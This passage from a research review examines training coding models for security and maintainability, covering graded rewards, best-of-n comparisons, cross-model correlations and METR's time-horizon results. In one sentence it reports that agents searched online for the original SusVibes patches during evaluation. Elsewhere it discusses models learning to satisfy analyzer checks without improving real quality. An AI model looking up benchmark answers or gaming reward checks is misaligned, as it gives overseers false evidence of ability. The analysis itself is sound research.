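They then trained the smaller model in two stages. It began by imitating 1,648 examples that they had produced with stronger models. Most were coding tasks, but 95 were about working out the security requirements of a feature and 110 were about writing security tests. The next stage was reinforcement learning with a graded reward:

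| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No patch | −1 |
| A patch that doesn't fit the code | −0.75 |
| Fails the functional and the security tests | −0.5 |
| Works but isn't secure | 0.5 |
| Works and is secure | 1 |

Suppose three of eight attempts fail both sets of tests, four work but are insecure, and one works and is secure. The mean reward is 0.19, so the secure attempt gets an advantage 2.6 times as large as each insecure working attempt. Training still reinforces the insecure working attempts because their reward of 0.5 is above the mean. It discourages them only when the mean rises above 0.5.

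The advantage is also the same for every word in an attempt, although a single line may have made the code secure. The researchers therefore tested an alternative to the second stage. They gave one copy of the model hints about the flaw to avoid, then trained the ordinary copy to bring its word-by-word predictions closer to those of the copy with hints. With this method, the model can learn even when all its attempts are insecure.

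The most relevant results are for types of weakness that weren't in the training data. The last column shows the secure solutions divided by the working ones.

| Tasks and training | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, before training | 20.5% | 7.7% | 38% |
| SusVibes, graded reward | 33.3% | 15.4% | 46% |
| SusVibes, hints | 38.5% | 19.2% | 50% |
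| BaxBench, before training | 31.4% | 10.7% | 34% |
| BaxBench, graded reward | 39.3% | 17.9% | 45% |
| BaxBench, hints | 40.0% | 13.6% | 34% |

With the graded reward, the model wrote more working code on both benchmarks, and a larger share of it was secure. With hints, its gain on BaxBench came entirely from writing more working code. There were few tasks (78 for SusVibes and 140 for BaxBench), and some of the "unseen" weaknesses are close relatives of familiar ones. For example, Wang and colleagues note that unsafe file uploads resemble path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside a permitted folder.

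Results also depended on how often the model could earn the full reward. On new web applications like those used in training, the graded reward helped raise the share of working and secure solutions from 18.5 to 33.9 percent. On features for existing projects, the share rose only from 13.3 to 14.0 percent. The model earned the full reward in about 30 percent of its training attempts on web applications, compared with 15 percent on existing projects. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate secure solutions, it wrote more working features for existing projects but fewer secure ones. It had apparently learned how to make the features work but not why the examples were secure.

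The training also helped with ordinary programming. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.9 to 65.0 percent after the imitation stage and was 63.4 percent after reinforcement learning. Learning from the stronger models' examples therefore explains the gain better than the security reward does. The researchers found that agents often searched online for the original SusVibes patches, so they prohibited this during evaluation.

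### Training compared with repeated attempts

A technique can appear to improve code just because it gives the model more attempts. Kadam therefore compared techniques against best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n solutions and a program keeps one. Kadam's program discarded solutions that failed the visible tests and kept the remaining one with the fewest serious analyzer warnings.

One experiment trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward for passing tests without analyzer warnings. The table gives the results for the larger model.

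| Measure | One attempt | Best of four | Trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| Model judge's rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 |
| Working and secure on CWEval, a set of coding tasks | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.2% |
| Correct on HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 94.0% | 88.3% |
| Correct on new contest problems | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.1% |

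Training cut the warnings by another third, but it made no clear difference to the judge's rating or the security tests, and human ratings hardly changed. The model had mostly become better at avoiding the analyzer's warnings. The drop on HumanEval+ is worrying, but the smaller Gemma model improved on that benchmark after the same training, and neither model changed significantly on the new contest problems. HumanEval+ is old enough that its answers may have been in the models' original training data, so the later training may have disrupted recall of those answers more than programming skill.

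Kadam then tested 66 prominent techniques, including prompts, review by other agents and further training, on the larger Gemma model. Fifty-one scored better than a single attempt on everything they were meant to improve. Only one, CodeChain, was clearly better than best-of-n on its main target, while 22 were clearly worse. Chance would produce about two such wins among 66 comparisons, so CodeChain's result isn't convincing.

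The training techniques still have some advantages. After training, nearly all of them need only one attempt per task, whereas best-of-n used about four. Three of the ten techniques scored better than best-of-two on everything they targeted. The comparison used only one fairly weak model, which solved 27 percent of the new contest problems in a single attempt. A stronger model might benefit from different techniques.

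The security results again depend heavily on the measure. Of the 29 techniques meant to improve security, 23 produced fewer warnings from a security detector than best-of-n did, but only six produced more code that both worked and resisted attack. Few researchers would have noticed such a discrepancy, because only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

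### Whether skill carries over to untested qualities

Those techniques rarely helped much, but stronger models wrote better code without them. Kadam compared thirteen models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and several leading open models. Those that solved more of the new contest problems also had fewer maintainability warnings (a correlation of −0.96), higher ratings from the judge (0.90) and more programs on BaxBench that both worked and were secure (0.97). Their code was hardly more efficient, with a correlation of 0.22 for the measure based on processor instructions.

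One explanation is that learning to pass tests also improves skills the tests don't directly measure. A model that works on a large project for hours has to read and change its own code, so writing clear code early makes it more likely to pass tests later. Understanding a program well enough to make it work could also help a model see how someone might attack it.

Another possible explanation is that developers also trained the stronger models on maintainability and security. The review includes 124 studies of ways to train models for code quality, so companies have many methods to choose from. In METR's study of project maintainers, GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which suggests that code quality depends on the developer's choices as well as the model's general ability.

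Part of the rise in security needs neither explanation, because BaxBench counts only programs that both work and resist the attacks. If half of every model's working programs were secure, a model with 30 percent working programs would score 15 percent and one with 70 percent would score 35 percent, even though the stronger model's working programs were no more likely to be secure. But some of the improvement must be real, because stronger models also had fewer security warnings per line. The correlations may also exaggerate how steadily quality rises, since two Gemma models and the older gpt-oss-120b were far behind the rest. The strongest models may also have had more computing power and better data in every part of their training, which could improve tested and untested qualities together.

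The lack of progress on efficiency is evidence against a general carry-over, but it is limited to small programs. Scores on GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that measure how much an agent speeds up an existing project, rose with general programming ability, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. Stronger models are evidently better at making code fast when that is the task, but they don't write faster small programs by default, perhaps because those programs already pass their tests.

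There is a similar gap in security on real projects. Across SusVibes tasks, each leading model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. What models learn from functional tests carries over to security at most partly, and any security training these models received was also incomplete.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another reason to doubt that gains spread widely. It found that progress had sped up on three measures dominated by programming and mathematics, which are easy to check and which companies had targeted. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working without tools, but it had too little early data to rule out an acceleration on this benchmark.

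A controlled experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same time, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other also for security and maintainability. During training, they would measure both copies with security attacks and follow-up changes not used in either reward. If the share of working code that is secure rose in the copy trained only on tests, that would be strong evidence that learning to pass tests also improves security. If it rose only in the other copy, the developers' extra training would better explain what happened in commercial models.

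*SecureVibe* and Kadam's training experiment come close to this, but neither includes a copy trained only on functional tests. Companies could also settle part of the question by publishing which qualities they rewarded.

### Tasks with and without an automatic score

METR's latest results cover a wider range of work than code quality. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

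Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but started from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks, citing MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

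Designing a useful test is somewhat like writing a good specification, since both involve deciding what matters before anyone can measure it. But neither task is ordinary software engineering, so a model's performance on them is only indirect evidence of whether it can design a maintainable program. The tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to scoring.

The estimated rate of progress on checkable tasks seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and accounting for failed human attempts lengthened them by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used better human testers for the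 harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

A long horizon on benchmark tasks doesn't guarantee a similar one at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gaps are large, but the projections combine METR's results with scores from other benchmarks, and the companies' figures cover research tasks. Missing context, unclear goals and the difficulty of checking results could all contribute to the gaps, but the comparison can't show how much each does.

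### Whether training can make models better than people at software

The best argument that training on test results can teach models to write good software is that the reward doesn't have to identify good software perfectly. Better attempts only have to earn more on average, and models must not be able to exploit the reward's mistakes easily. Tests have been good enough for models to match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks. When another quality lags, developers can build a check for it, as *SecureVibe* did with security tests. They can also use model checkers to look for timing errors and count processor instructions to measure efficiency.

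Developers could reward maintainability without defining it. *SlopCodeBench* already makes agents extend their own programs to meet a series of new requirements. If training gave the reward only after the last change, a model that wrote confusing code at the start would often fail later and receive less reward. People would still have to devise realistic changes, but they wouldn't have to agree on what clear code looks like.

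The best argument against adding more checks to training is that each one covers only part of the quality it is meant to measure, and training pushes a model towards whatever the check accepts. In Kadam's experiment, a third of the remaining warnings disappeared while the other measures of quality stayed about the same. Better checks also cost more, and rubrics as careful as FrontierCode's would be very expensive to produce in the numbers that training needs. To check whether software meets users' needs, someone still has to find out what users want, and users may not know until they have tried the software.

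The evidence favours the optimistic argument for qualities that have an accurate check that is practical to run, which includes much of correctness and a growing part of security. The evidence is much weaker for maintainability over years. A training system can put code through a dozen invented changes in an afternoon, but the changes the bank will really need depend on laws, customers and business decisions that don't exist yet. If the invented changes are too predictable, a model will learn to prepare for them and may still write code that is hard for the bank to adapt.
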